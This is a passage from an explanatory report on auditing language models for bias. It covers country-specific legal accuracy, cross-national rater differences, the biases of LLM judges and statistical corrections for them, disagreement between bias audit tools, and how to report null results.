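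This design has the advantage of using the same problems for every country. *LegalScope* (2026), whose exams differ by country, reports average exam scores of 82.5 for the United Kingdom, 74.0 for the United States, 65.7 for Australia and 60.2 for China, but warns that these differences reflect the exams' sources and formats, not the difficulty of each country's law.

Newer models can still be weak on national law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access and told them to apply Colombian law. The best model answered 90.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but on written answers no model scored above about 0.45 out of 1 for correctness. That score measures how closely an answer matches an expert's reference answer, not the share of answers that were right. In a separate check, only about half of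 the legal provisions the models cited were correct. The study did not test another country's law, so its results show poor reliability on Colombian law but not a bias against it.

Models can also mix up different countries' rules even when they can apply each one correctly on its own. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presented the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law. When the question named one of the three places, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 98.3% of the time. When the models had to match conclusions to all three places, GPT-5.6 got every match right in 43.7% of cases and Claude in 86.9%.

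If GPT-5.6 had answered each part of the matching task as reliably as it answered the single questions, it would have got all three parts right about 99% of the time. The drop suggests confusion between countries more than missing knowledge. But Yang and colleagues kept only questions on which three other models, including GPT-5.5, agreed, which makes high scores easier to reach. Oddly, GPT-5.5's successor still failed most of the matching questions, perhaps partly because of the answer format.

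In the study of three cities, responses that recurred more often over the ten runs were less likely to contain errors, so repeating a request can help an auditor detect weak knowledge. Repetition will not reliably reveal that a model has assumed the wrong country, because a model that always assumes the United States will give the user in Berlin the same American answer ten times.

### Do raters in different countries judge differently?

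Raters also bring assumptions from the places they live. In D3CODE, an early large test from 2024, about 4,300 people in more than ten countries rated how offensive social media comments were. Saakyan and colleagues reanalysed the ratings with the mixed-effects method described earlier and found that raters' cultural region explained 5.2% of the variance between them, much more than age and gender did. In CREHate, a dataset of toxicity ratings from five countries, region explained only 0.4%. Adding region to a model that already included demographics significantly improved the fit in six of the eight datasets they examined.

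Groups of countries can disagree strongly about particular items even when the average effect is small. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four groups using two scales from the World Values Survey, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items looked unsafe to exactly one group. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries found a comment calling the Roman Catholic Church "disgusting" offensive, but all five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries did.

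The 10% is a rough estimate because groups can have as few as three raters, and two of the three can be enough to flag an item if the other groups clearly consider it safe. If raters everywhere had the same 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, two or more in a group of three would do so 22% of the time. A stricter threshold lowers the 10% to about 3%.

These studies concern taste, offence and safety, where upbringing matters. Saakyan and colleagues therefore recommend recording where raters were born or have lived longest, rather than where they live now. Auditing legal advice requires different information. A person who grew up in Mexico and works in Berlin may judge an insult by Mexican standards, but German rules usually govern their unemployment insurance. Living in Germany also does not qualify someone to check an answer about German law.

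The most informative study would have lawyers from several legal systems grade the same AI answers, but no such study appears to exist. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026) reviews research on grading written legal answers and describes experiments with American law professors and with German exam correctors, but the graders in each experiment came from one system. The same is true of *LEXam* (2025), in which three lawyers with Swiss degrees graded 50 answers. Their scores differed by an average of 1.95 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

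The nearest substitute is *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann and colleagues, 2021), which gave 299 judges from seven countries the same international criminal appeal to decide. The judges' use of documents and their written reasons varied between countries, but not between common-law and civil-law systems. A study of AI answers should therefore compare individual countries and not just the two legal traditions. It would also need several lawyers per country. Three lawyers trained in one country differ by about two points, so a two-point gap between one German and one American may come from their legal training or from one being stricter.

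### Asking, stating the scope and recruiting by place

Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is when the answer depends on local rules and the user hasn't said. If it must answer first, it should briefly compare the rules in a few countries or state at the start which country it has assumed. They have not tested these recommendations with users. They acknowledge that repeated questions are tiresome, especially for newcomers who don't know the local terms, and that long comparisons are hard to read.

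Whether a model should ask for the user's country or assume one depends on how likely the assumption is to be right. Suppose that following the wrong country's rules is 20 times as bad for a user as having to answer a question about location (an invented figure). The model should then ask unless it is more than 95% sure of the country. Now suppose it states the country it has assumed, and 80% of the users for whom this is wrong notice and ask again, which is as much trouble as answering a question. The average harm from a wrong assumption falls from 20 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 4.8, so the model can answer straight away if it is more than about 79% sure. Stating the assumed country could replace many questions, but only if users read the statement, and nobody has measured whether they do in this setting.

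Naming a country may not be enough. An American who asks about unemployment insurance also needs to name a state. Asking users where they live also only keeps the model from assuming the wrong place. A model told that a tenant lives in Sydney may still misstate the Residential Tenancies Act.

Training on preference data could make a model more or less likely to ask which country a user is in. Suppose raters compare an American answer about unemployment insurance with a reply that asks for the user's country. For raters in the United States, the American answer is correct and saves time, while most raters elsewhere would probably prefer the question. As with the overhanging tree, the mix of raters can then determine which reply the reward model scores higher, so the model could learn to assume American rules even if every rater judges sensibly. Recruiting raters in more countries would help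 only if the replies they compare include one that asks for the user's country.

*Pluralis v0.1* (2026) shows how recruitment by place can work. Three raters judge each response for their own locale. They rate safety and cultural appropriateness separately, and can mark either as "unsure" if they explain why. Agreement was highest in Bangladesh and Singapore, at 0.91 to 1.00 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Such a panel can judge whether an answer suits local customs. To check law, a developer would need qualified lawyers in each place, requests that name the place, and a separate rating for whether the cited rule exists and applies there.

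## Can a language model do the auditing?

The largest audits described so far depended on LLM judges. Bruinsma and colleagues collected 148,302 texts for their Swedish test. One person reading full-time, at a minute per text, would need more than a year to finish them. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, put the cost of 1,000 verdicts at $0.31 to $7.28, depending on which of five current models was used. At those prices, grading all the Swedish texts would cost roughly $50 to $1,100.

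An audit of this kind depends on two models, the one being tested and the judge. If the judge is biased, the audit may report a bias that the tested model doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

### Setting up and checking a judge

The auditor starts with a rubric that defines what the judge should look for and what each score means. A few graded examples can show where one score ends and the next begins. The auditor also has to specify a format for the verdict that a program can read. In one experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), the program counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. The researchers hadn't logged how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the result came from judging.

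To check a model used as a judge, people grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which audited how models treat countries in international conflicts, checked its judge carefully. The judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and the audit covered no other Anthropic model. A second judge from another developer rescored every pair of answers, both judges rescored some pairs with the country names hidden, and two people independently rated 50 pairs. The two judges ranked the models consistently, and hiding the names changed little. A sample of 50 pairs is large enough to reveal a bad judge but too small to detect a slight bias. If the judge errs on 10% of pairs, the margin of error on that figure is about 8 percentage points.

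Raw agreement with people can mislead. If 5% of answers are biased, a judge that never flags anything agrees with a perfect rater 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which Wang and Suresh also used to check their labels, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the judge that flags nothing, kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0. People's agreement with one another is a useful benchmark for a judge's kappa. On one dataset, Yang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.75 for the best judge and 0.92 for people. On another, the best judge reached 0.62 and people reached 0.56, so the human labels were too inconsistent to show how good the judge was.

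### Order, length and tone

Many model judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers in each comparison and measured how often the verdict changed, then subtracted how often it changed when they repeated the request without swapping. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for each of five judges from 2026.

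Other tests still find large order effects. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), when judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Those figures include random changes, and two summaries of the same text may be so similar that little besides order separates them. An auditor who always shows the Democratic answer first could mistake an order effect for a political lean. Asking in both orders and counting a reversal as a tie prevents this, but it also discards any real preference in the reversed pairs.

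GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five of the 2026 judges penalised it, sometimes so heavily that they rejected the better answer. Emotional tone still affects their verdicts. This matters in political audits because a judge that marks down angry prose will give lower scores to whichever side's requests produce more of it. The researchers caution that the emotional rewrites may also have made the answers less clear.

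Cheaper judges can have the same faults as earlier ones. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed verdict without writing any text, and cost about a thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight, and all were biased by the order of the answers. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

### A preference for familiar text

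A judge that ranks its own answer first may have written the best one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing a judge's votes for its own wrong answers with its votes for the wrong answers of a similarly capable model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares different judges' rankings of the same answer to a medical question, and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Removing the rubric did not weaken the effect. The effect was also about as strong when the models' names were hidden, so hiding them offers little protection.

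Judges can also favour other models from the same family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available support, while the other judges gave them 54.4%, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's judge favoured Yi's answers by the same margin, 49.7% against 42.1%.

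Across the four families, the correct comparison shows that judges favor their own family by an average of 6.7 points. A more obvious comparison, between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the others, is misleading because it also reflects answer quality. It gives 16 points for Qwen, which wrote the strongest answers, and about zero for Yi, which wrote the weakest. Much of the preference seems to come from familiarity, because accounting for how predictable the judge found each text reduced the estimated effect by 61%. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test with three judges, found no strong sign of this preference.

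### Dialect, spelling and language

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models the same short texts in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. On average, the models called the dialect version professional 77 percentage points less often and toxic 9 points more often. Some human raters might also call the dialect unprofessional, but the toxicity result is harder to defend because the two versions make the same statements. The test used only 35 pairs of texts, which Törnberg produced by applying known features of the dialect. Comparing a model's labels with a small set of human labels would probably not reveal the problem, especially if few of the labelled texts are in the dialect.

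Typing mistakes can have a similar effect. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 3,822 answers to questions such as which of two named workers lacked stamina. Four judges had to decide whether each answer picked one of the two people or neither. Picking either person counted as biased, whether or not the choice matched a stereotype. The researchers then added typos to roughly a quarter of the words. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest judge, changed 240 verdicts from neutral to biased and only 2 the other way. GPT-5.4 changed 30 from neutral to biased and 24 the other way.

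The language of a comparison also affects the verdict. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, Yin (2026) translated 419 comparisons, each with a known better answer, into Chinese and into a mixture of Chinese and English. Four judges each changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their verdicts compared with the English originals. All four were most accurate in English. GPT-4.1 Mini, for instance, scored 78.8% in English and 72.8% in Chinese.

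To test whether the judges preferred English, Yin also showed them the better answer alongside its Chinese translation. They called a tie in 82 to 98% of cases, and otherwise chose the Chinese version more often. The judges were therefore less reliable in Chinese but not prejudiced against it. Yin did not repeat identical requests, so some of the changed verdicts may be random. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) reports that language preference varied by judge. When the question was in a language other than English, some judges almost always preferred the English answer and others almost always preferred the one in the question's language.

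### Political content

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested three judges on answers written to be clearly left-wing, clearly right-wing or balanced. On a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning, the averages were +50.1 for left-wing, −62.3 for right-wing and +15.5 for balanced. A judge like this would rate a perfectly balanced chatbot as mildly left-leaning. But the test used only one balanced answer, which may itself have leaned slightly left.

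A judge may also agree with some groups more than others. In one dataset, *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found that a model disagreed with 38% of the labels from Black raters and 23 to 30% of those from other ethnic groups. Two other datasets showed no such difference.

### How a judge creates a bias

These faults do the most damage when they affect one group's answers more than another's. Suppose a chatbot gives biased answers to 5% of left-wing requests and 5% of right-wing ones. The judge catches 90% of the biased answers on each side, but it also flags 2% of the unbiased answers to left-wing requests and 6% of those to right-wing requests, perhaps because it misreads some right-wing vocabulary as hostile.

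- Left-wing requests: 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 2% = 6.4%
- Right-wing requests: 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 6% = 10.2%

The auditor reports a gap of 3.8 percentage points, all of it from the judge. With 1,000 answers on each side, the gap is about three times its standard error, and more answers would only make the false finding look more certain.

If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, the calculation can run backwards. Let s be the share of biased answers that the judge catches (its sensitivity) and f the share of sound answers that it wrongly flags. Then

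observed rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

and therefore

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

For the left-wing requests this gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 5%, and for the right-wing ones (0.102 − 0.06) / (0.90 − 0.06) = 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

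The correction works only with separate error rates for each side. An auditor who pooled the two sides would find that the judge wrongly flags 4% of sound answers. Correcting both sides with that 4% rate gives 2.8% and 7.2%, so the false gap grows from 3.8 points to 4.4.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in a comparison of two models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with error rates shared by both models widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. The judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: s − f was only 0.09 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from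 −64 to +53 points because the formula divides by s − f. An auditor with a judge this poor needs a better one or more human labels.

### Anthropic's check of its own judge

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade answers in its test of political even-handedness, and had GPT-5 regrade a subsample of 250 prompts as a check. The two models agreed 92% of the time on whether a pair of answers was even-handed. Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed 94% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise.

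These figures include agreement by chance. If both judges labeled 90% of pairs even-handed, which is roughly the average for the six models in the test, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. Agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of about 0.56, which is respectable but much less impressive.

Anthropic also correlated the judges' overall scores for the models. For even-handedness, the correlation was 0.86 between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 and above 0.99 between the two Claude judges. Correlation doesn't measure whether judges agree on the general level of the scores, so two judges could correlate perfectly even if one gave every model ten points more than the other.

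Sonnet 4.5's and GPT-5's ratings differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the disputed pairs and found that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair even-handed when one answer sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex. GPT-5 also accepted some pairs in which both answers helped but one was clearly more persuasive. Claude marked both kinds of pairs as uneven.

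Claude's reading seems closer to the rubric, which calls for similar depth and evidence, but Llama 4's score of 66% partly reflects how strictly the judge applied it. The judges' cut-offs also differed slightly, because Anthropic could use Claude's internal probabilities but had only GPT-5's written verdicts. Labels from people outside Anthropic on the disputed pairs would be better evidence of which judge was right.

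### When one model audits another

A second model can also review each verdict. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-72B answer multiple-choice questions whose prompts contained a misleading cue, such as a claim that experts preferred a wrong answer. A second model, the auditor, read Qwen's reasoning and gave the final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three auditors.

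| Misleading cue | Qwen alone | Audited by GPT-4o | Audited by GLM-5 | Audited by Kimi-K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people chose it | 83.0 | 88.7 | 57.5 | 40.0 |
| Experts recommend it | 66.5 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant remark | 95.5 | 94.0 | 93.0 | 80.5 |
| The user prefers it | 65.5 | 64.0 | 89.0 | 71.5 |

Many of the audits made the answers worse. Kimi-K2.5 resisted the first three cues better than any other model when it answered alone, but it did badly after reading Qwen's reasoning. Evidently, a model that is hard to mislead directly isn't necessarily good at correcting another model's mistakes.

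Choosing the best auditor for each cue raised average accuracy on held-out questions from 80.5% with Qwen alone to 88.4%. But Kimi-K2.5 averaged 88.6% on its own, so replacing the judge would have worked about as well as auditing it. Auditing makes more sense when a company can't change its judge.

The method also requires the auditor to know in advance which kind of cue to expect. Each figure in the table is based on 200 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The researchers inserted every cue deliberately and did not test demographic or political bias, which rarely comes with such an obvious cue.

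### Shared error

A second judge is useful only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 6% of sound answers, and the auditor counts an answer as biased only if both flag it. If their mistakes are independent, the false alarm rate falls to 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36%. If both learned the same mistaken association from similar data, they flag the same answers and the rate stays at 6%. The judges also agree more in the second case, so high agreement cannot show that their verdicts are right. The judges in *PoliticsBench* agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, but all placed the balanced answer left of centre.

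Repeated votes from one judge add very little information. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation between the errors in such votes at 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. By Kish's formula from the discussion of human raters, five votes are worth about 1.04 independent votes when the correlation is 0.95, and about 1.3 when it is 0.7. Mixing judges from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

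The judge can also share errors with the audited model. If both default to American answers, the judge may accept one for a question from Berlin, which is why the Brown audit relied on a human annotator. Choosing a judge from another developer reduces the risk of self-preference, but developers train on much of the same public text, so some shared errors will probably remain.

### How many human labels are enough?

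Using an LLM judge is defensible if people can apply the rubric consistently and have labelled a random sample of answers from each group the audit compares. The sample also has to be large enough to rule out the judge's errors as the source of the reported difference.

Published examples suggest using a few hundred labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough for a common behaviour, but not for a bias that affects 5% of answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs as similar, so its false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. That range includes both the 2% and the 6% in the political example.

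The next table shows the approximate margin of error, in percentage points, for the difference between the two sides in that example under three methods. It assumes that the judge grades a very large number of answers.

| Human labels per side | Human labels alone | Judge with the correction above | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±4.3 | ±4.6 | ±3.1 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 | ±2.1 | ±1.4 |

With 200 labels per side, the correction cannot rule out a real gap as large as the false 3.8-point gap. Even with 1,000 labels per side, it does slightly worse than using the human labels alone, because errors in the estimate of f have a large effect when bias is rare.

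The combined method, known as PPI++, starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample. It adjusts that rate by part of the difference between the judge's rates on all the answers and on the sample. The worse the judge, the smaller the adjustment. In this example, using the judge improves the estimate about as much as doubling the number of human labels. Fiedler also found this method the most dependable in the biology comparison, where it gave the right sign but overstated Gemma's lead.

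A reported failure rate of zero also needs to be checked against human labels. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in a commercial AI agent's conversations and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. Without human labels, a reader could not have told whether that batch's true rate was zero or high.

The choice of labellers matters as much as their number. For a political audit, the labellers should include supporters of both sides, and the auditor should estimate the judge's error rates separately from each side's labels. If Republicans and Democrats disagree about which answers are biased, the formula has no single true rate to recover, so the auditor should publish a corrected figure based on each group's labels.

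## Do audits agree with one another, and what does a clean result show?

A bias test score helps an employer choose between two language models only if another reasonable test would rank them in the same order. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* by running ten audit tools on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. Most of the tools found bias, but they disagreed on which models were most biased.

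### Ten tools and ten models

All ten tools tested for gender bias about occupations. The researchers wrote 268 test items covering 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 items per tool, and sent each item to every model three times through the same service. They converted the results to a common scale, on which a positive score means the model favoured men or followed the stereotype and a negative score means it favoured women.

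| Tool | What the model does | Average score | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Writes a description of a person | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers survey questions about work | +0.19 | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.00 | None |
| BOLD | Continues a text freely | −0.04 | None |
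| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | −0.04 | None |
| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| BBQ | Answers questions the text leaves open | Near zero | None |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | Near zero | 0.39, due to one model |

Guey and colleagues report that the first eight tools all detected bias, because the confidence interval for each tool's average excluded zero. But for this test they dropped the plus and minus signs before averaging the models' scores, so the average would be above zero even if the scores scattered around zero by chance. If a model answered 30 items by coin toss, with each answer counting as +1 or −1, it would typically score about 0.14 from zero. The unsigned average was also 0.14 for Reference Letters, and only 0.04 for Discrim-Eval. The evidence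 is much stronger for Marked Personas, WinoBias, OpinionQA, Hiring and BiasLab, whose signed averages kept the same direction in at least 95% of random resamples of the items.

The researchers rebuilt all ten tools from their published descriptions instead of running the original programs, so some of the disagreement between tools could come from the rebuilding. The results for Reference Letters and BOLD are the most doubtful, because the rebuilt versions score texts with word lists, while the originals used trained classifiers.

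### Do the tools rank the models alike?

Kendall's W measures how well several rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Each of m tools ranks n models, and Rᵢ is the sum of the ranks that model i receives:

W = 12 × Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n))

R̄ is the average of these sums. If three tools rank three models identically, the sums are 3, 6 and 9, and W is 12 × 18 / 216 = 1. If one tool reverses the order, the sums are 5, 6 and 7, and W falls to 0.11.

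Random rankings also agree a little, so W has to be compared with the values expected by chance. Guey and colleagues shuffled the eight tools' rankings 20,000 times. The average W was 0.12, and only 5% of the shuffles gave more than 0.23. The real rankings gave 0.07, and 83% of the shuffles gave at least that much (p = 0.83). Leaving out BiasLab, the researchers' own tool, made little difference.

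Mistral Large had the most stereotyped score on WinoBias (+0.83) but scored 0.00 on Hiring. Qwen3-235B had the most extreme score on Hiring (−0.83) but a fairly low one on WinoBias (+0.18). A buyer looking for the less biased of the two models would choose Qwen based on WinoBias but Mistral based on Hiring.

This disagreement may arise because the tools measure different things or because they measure the same thing too imprecisely.

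### Reliability and the length of a test

A test is reliable if a fresh sample of questions would give much the same result. To estimate this, an auditor can divide the items into two halves, score every model on each half, and correlate the two sets of scores. Each half is shorter than the full test and therefore noisier, so the auditor applies the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a test k times as long:

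new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Marked Personas, the correlation between the halves was about 0.24. Doubling the length gives 2 × 0.24 / 1.24 = 0.39 for the full 40 items. Solving the formula for k shows how much longer the test would have to be to reach a target reliability t:

k = t(1 − r) / (r(1 − t))

With r = 0.392 and a target of 0.8, k is 0.8 × 0.608 / (0.392 × 0.2) = 6.2, so Marked Personas would need about 248 items. By the same calculation, Hiring would need about 38 items instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32.

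These are rough estimates, because the confidence interval for the reliability of Marked Personas runs from −0.20 to 0.97. Five items would be enough at the top of that range, but no number of similar items would help if the reliability were zero or below. The formula also assumes that the new items resemble the old ones without repeating them. Asking the same 40 questions three times, as the researchers did, shows only whether the models' answers are stable.

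Unreliable tests can't agree closely even if they measure the same thing. The highest correlation to expect between two tests is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab, this is √(0.39 × 0.11) = 0.21. Across all pairs of the eight tools, with the unusable reliabilities set to zero, the average is about 0.10. This corresponds to a W of about 0.21, below the 0.23 needed for significance. The comparison would probably not have found significant agreement even if all eight tools measured exactly the same thing.

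### What six weaker models add

A test also looks unreliable when the models are too similar to tell apart. Guey and colleagues checked for this by adding six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, to the ten leading ones. If similarity was the problem, each tool should become more reliable with the more varied set, and if the tools also measured the same thing, their rankings should begin to agree.

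Reliability improved from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA, but agreement between the tools did not improve. W was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, and neither figure was significant. Only two of the six tools in this comparison rated the weaker group as more biased than the leading one. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tools probably measure different things, though they do not regard this as proven.

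The control supports that conclusion less than it appears to, because BiasLab and OpinionQA were still unreliable after the change. With reliabilities of 0.22 and 0.13, the highest correlation to expect between them was √(0.22 × 0.13) = 0.17. The researchers also did not run the two most reliable tools, Hiring and WinoBias, on the weaker models. Under either explanation, a buyer cannot use one of these short tests to rank similar models. The remedy, however, depends on which explanation is right. Longer tests would reduce noise, but they would not make a pronoun test predict hiring decisions.

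### Forced choices and free writing

The direction of the bias is better evidence that the tools measure different things. When models had to pick one of two equal candidates, they picked the woman about 68% of the time on average (a score of −0.37). But when the same models wrote descriptions of people or interpreted pronouns, they followed the usual stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class, with eight of the tools and 124 new items. The models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 hiring decisions, but the models' free descriptions still leaned mildly towards the stereotype (+0.30). Developers may have trained models to avoid favouring a privileged candidate when the choice is obvious, without changing what the models write by default.

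A forced choice turns even a tiny preference into a win, so the 273 decisions do not show that a model would reject nearly every applicant from an elite background. If a model rated the working-class candidate 7.1 out of 10 and the other 7.0 every time, the first would win 100% of the choices, but an employer who interviewed everyone rated above 6 would interview both. This may be why Discrim-Eval, which also asks for decisions but lets the model say yes to everyone, found no overall preference.

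Forced choices can also create a difference where there is no bias. *Beyond the Name* (2026) analysed 41,717 résumé comparisons by nine open models. The impact ratio under forced choice was 0.39, far below the four-fifths threshold, but it resulted from the answer format and the order of the candidates. Showing each pair in both orders helps, as it does with LLM judges, and so does letting the model call a tie.

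Results also vary with the hiring format. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), 18 models departed further from the fair outcome when they scored and shortlisted candidates than when they compared them directly. The study defined the fair outcome differently for each format, which may explain part of the gap. Asking the models to explain their decisions reduced bias in some and increased it in others.

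Small changes in wording can change scores even within one test. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models 22 versions of BBQ that differed only in how they labelled the answer options and whether the model answered before or after giving its reasons. For a typical model and topic, the choice of version explained 55% of the variation in scores on questions with a clear answer and 61% on ambiguous ones. Chance alone would account for about 19%, given 22 versions and five runs of each. Some models moved from one end of the ranking to the other between versions.

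These percentages are shares of the variation, which may itself be small. Tang and colleagues report that one model's score for bias about physical appearance was 57 times as large in one version as in another. The two scores were +0.122 and −0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, and dividing by a number so close to zero exaggerates the difference. Still, a change of 0.12 is enough to reorder models that all score near zero.

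Tang and colleagues propose watching models in conversation instead. Two copies of a model discuss a question, and the researchers measure how often one adopts the other's answer, depending on the race, gender or age assigned to either copy. Across 8 million conversations, they found patterns that were specific to each model and recurred with different sets of questions. The question-and-answer tests lacked this kind of stability. But being easily persuaded by a peer is another kind of behaviour, and it may not predict whom a model would hire.

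### The exception for age

For bias about age, the tools agreed more than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but Guey and colleagues set this result aside. It covers only seven models, because the other three had no usable score on one of the tools. The confidence interval for W runs from 0.07 to 0.50, and the Hiring tool ranked the models quite differently from the rest. The agreement was also no longer significant when they removed either the tools that had been saturated in the gender test (p = 0.054) or the two tools whose scores barely varied on age (p = 0.14).

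The first of those removals is hard to justify because it excludes BBQ, which was nearly useless for gender but separated the models on age better than almost any other tool. The change from 0.012 to 0.054 is also small, and removing tools always reduces statistical power somewhat. The result is weak evidence of real agreement about age, and confirming it would require a larger set of models.

### When a test finds nothing

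All ten models followed gender stereotypes when they wrote freely, but they scored between −0.01 and +0.01 on BBQ's gender questions, which on its own would suggest that none of them was biased. Those questions are saturated because nearly all the models have learned to answer that the text doesn't give enough information. BiasAsker is nearly saturated too. The median model called the two groups equal in 98% of its answers, although Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 45%.

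Saturation depends on the models and the topic as well as the test. BBQ separated models again when the researchers added the six weaker ones, which still gave stereotyped answers. An auditor can check for saturation by running the test on a model with a known bias. If that model also gets a clean result, the test cannot detect that bias.

A clean result may also hold only for simple prompts, as in the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks described earlier. Once they added realistic details about the employer, the gap depended on which of four anti-bias instructions the prompt contained, and it reached 15 percentage points in the worst combination.

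Claude Sonnet 4 declined every gender item in the Hiring test, saying it could not decide based on names. Refusing may well be right, but it leaves no score. On age, the model refused 83% of the items and avoided choosing in the rest, while on social class it refused only 8%. Guey and colleagues therefore recommend reporting "declined" as a third outcome next to the bias score.

Combining refusals and choices into one score can hide a bias. Suppose a model declines 80 of 100 choices between a man and a woman, and picks the man in 15 of the other 20. Counting refusals as neutral gives a mild-looking score of (15 − 5) / 100 = +0.10. Among the 20 choices it made, the score is +0.50. A user who rewords the request until the model answers would see the larger bias.

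### How to report that an audit found no bias

When an audit finds no significant difference, the auditor can rearrange the sample-size formulas given earlier to calculate the smallest gap the audit was likely to detect. Suppose an auditor tests 500 pairs of applications, and the two decisions differ in 10% of them. The smallest gap that the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 3.9 percentage points. If it finds a gap of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.3 to +3.3 points. The auditor can report that the gap is probably no larger than 3.3 points, which is more informative than saying the test found no bias.

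In an equivalence test, the auditor chooses the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checks whether the data rule out a larger one in either direction. Guey and colleagues used such a test to compare American and Chinese models. The two groups' average scores were +0.03 and +0.02, and the test ruled out a difference of more than 0.1 (p = 0.044). With a limit of 0.08, it would not have shown equivalence (p = 0.084), so the conclusion depends on the limit.

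Averages can also be close to zero because opposite biases cancel. GPT-5.2's average over the eight tools was −0.05, although it scored −0.62 on Hiring and +0.24 on OpinionQA. The equivalence test therefore shows that the two groups of models lean in similar directions on average, not that either group is unbiased.

### Looking for bias inside the model

Auditors with access to a model's internals can look for demographic information directly. A language model turns the text it reads into long lists of numbers, called its internal representation. A linear probe is a classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict which demographic group a text concerns. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) work out when such a probe can succeed.

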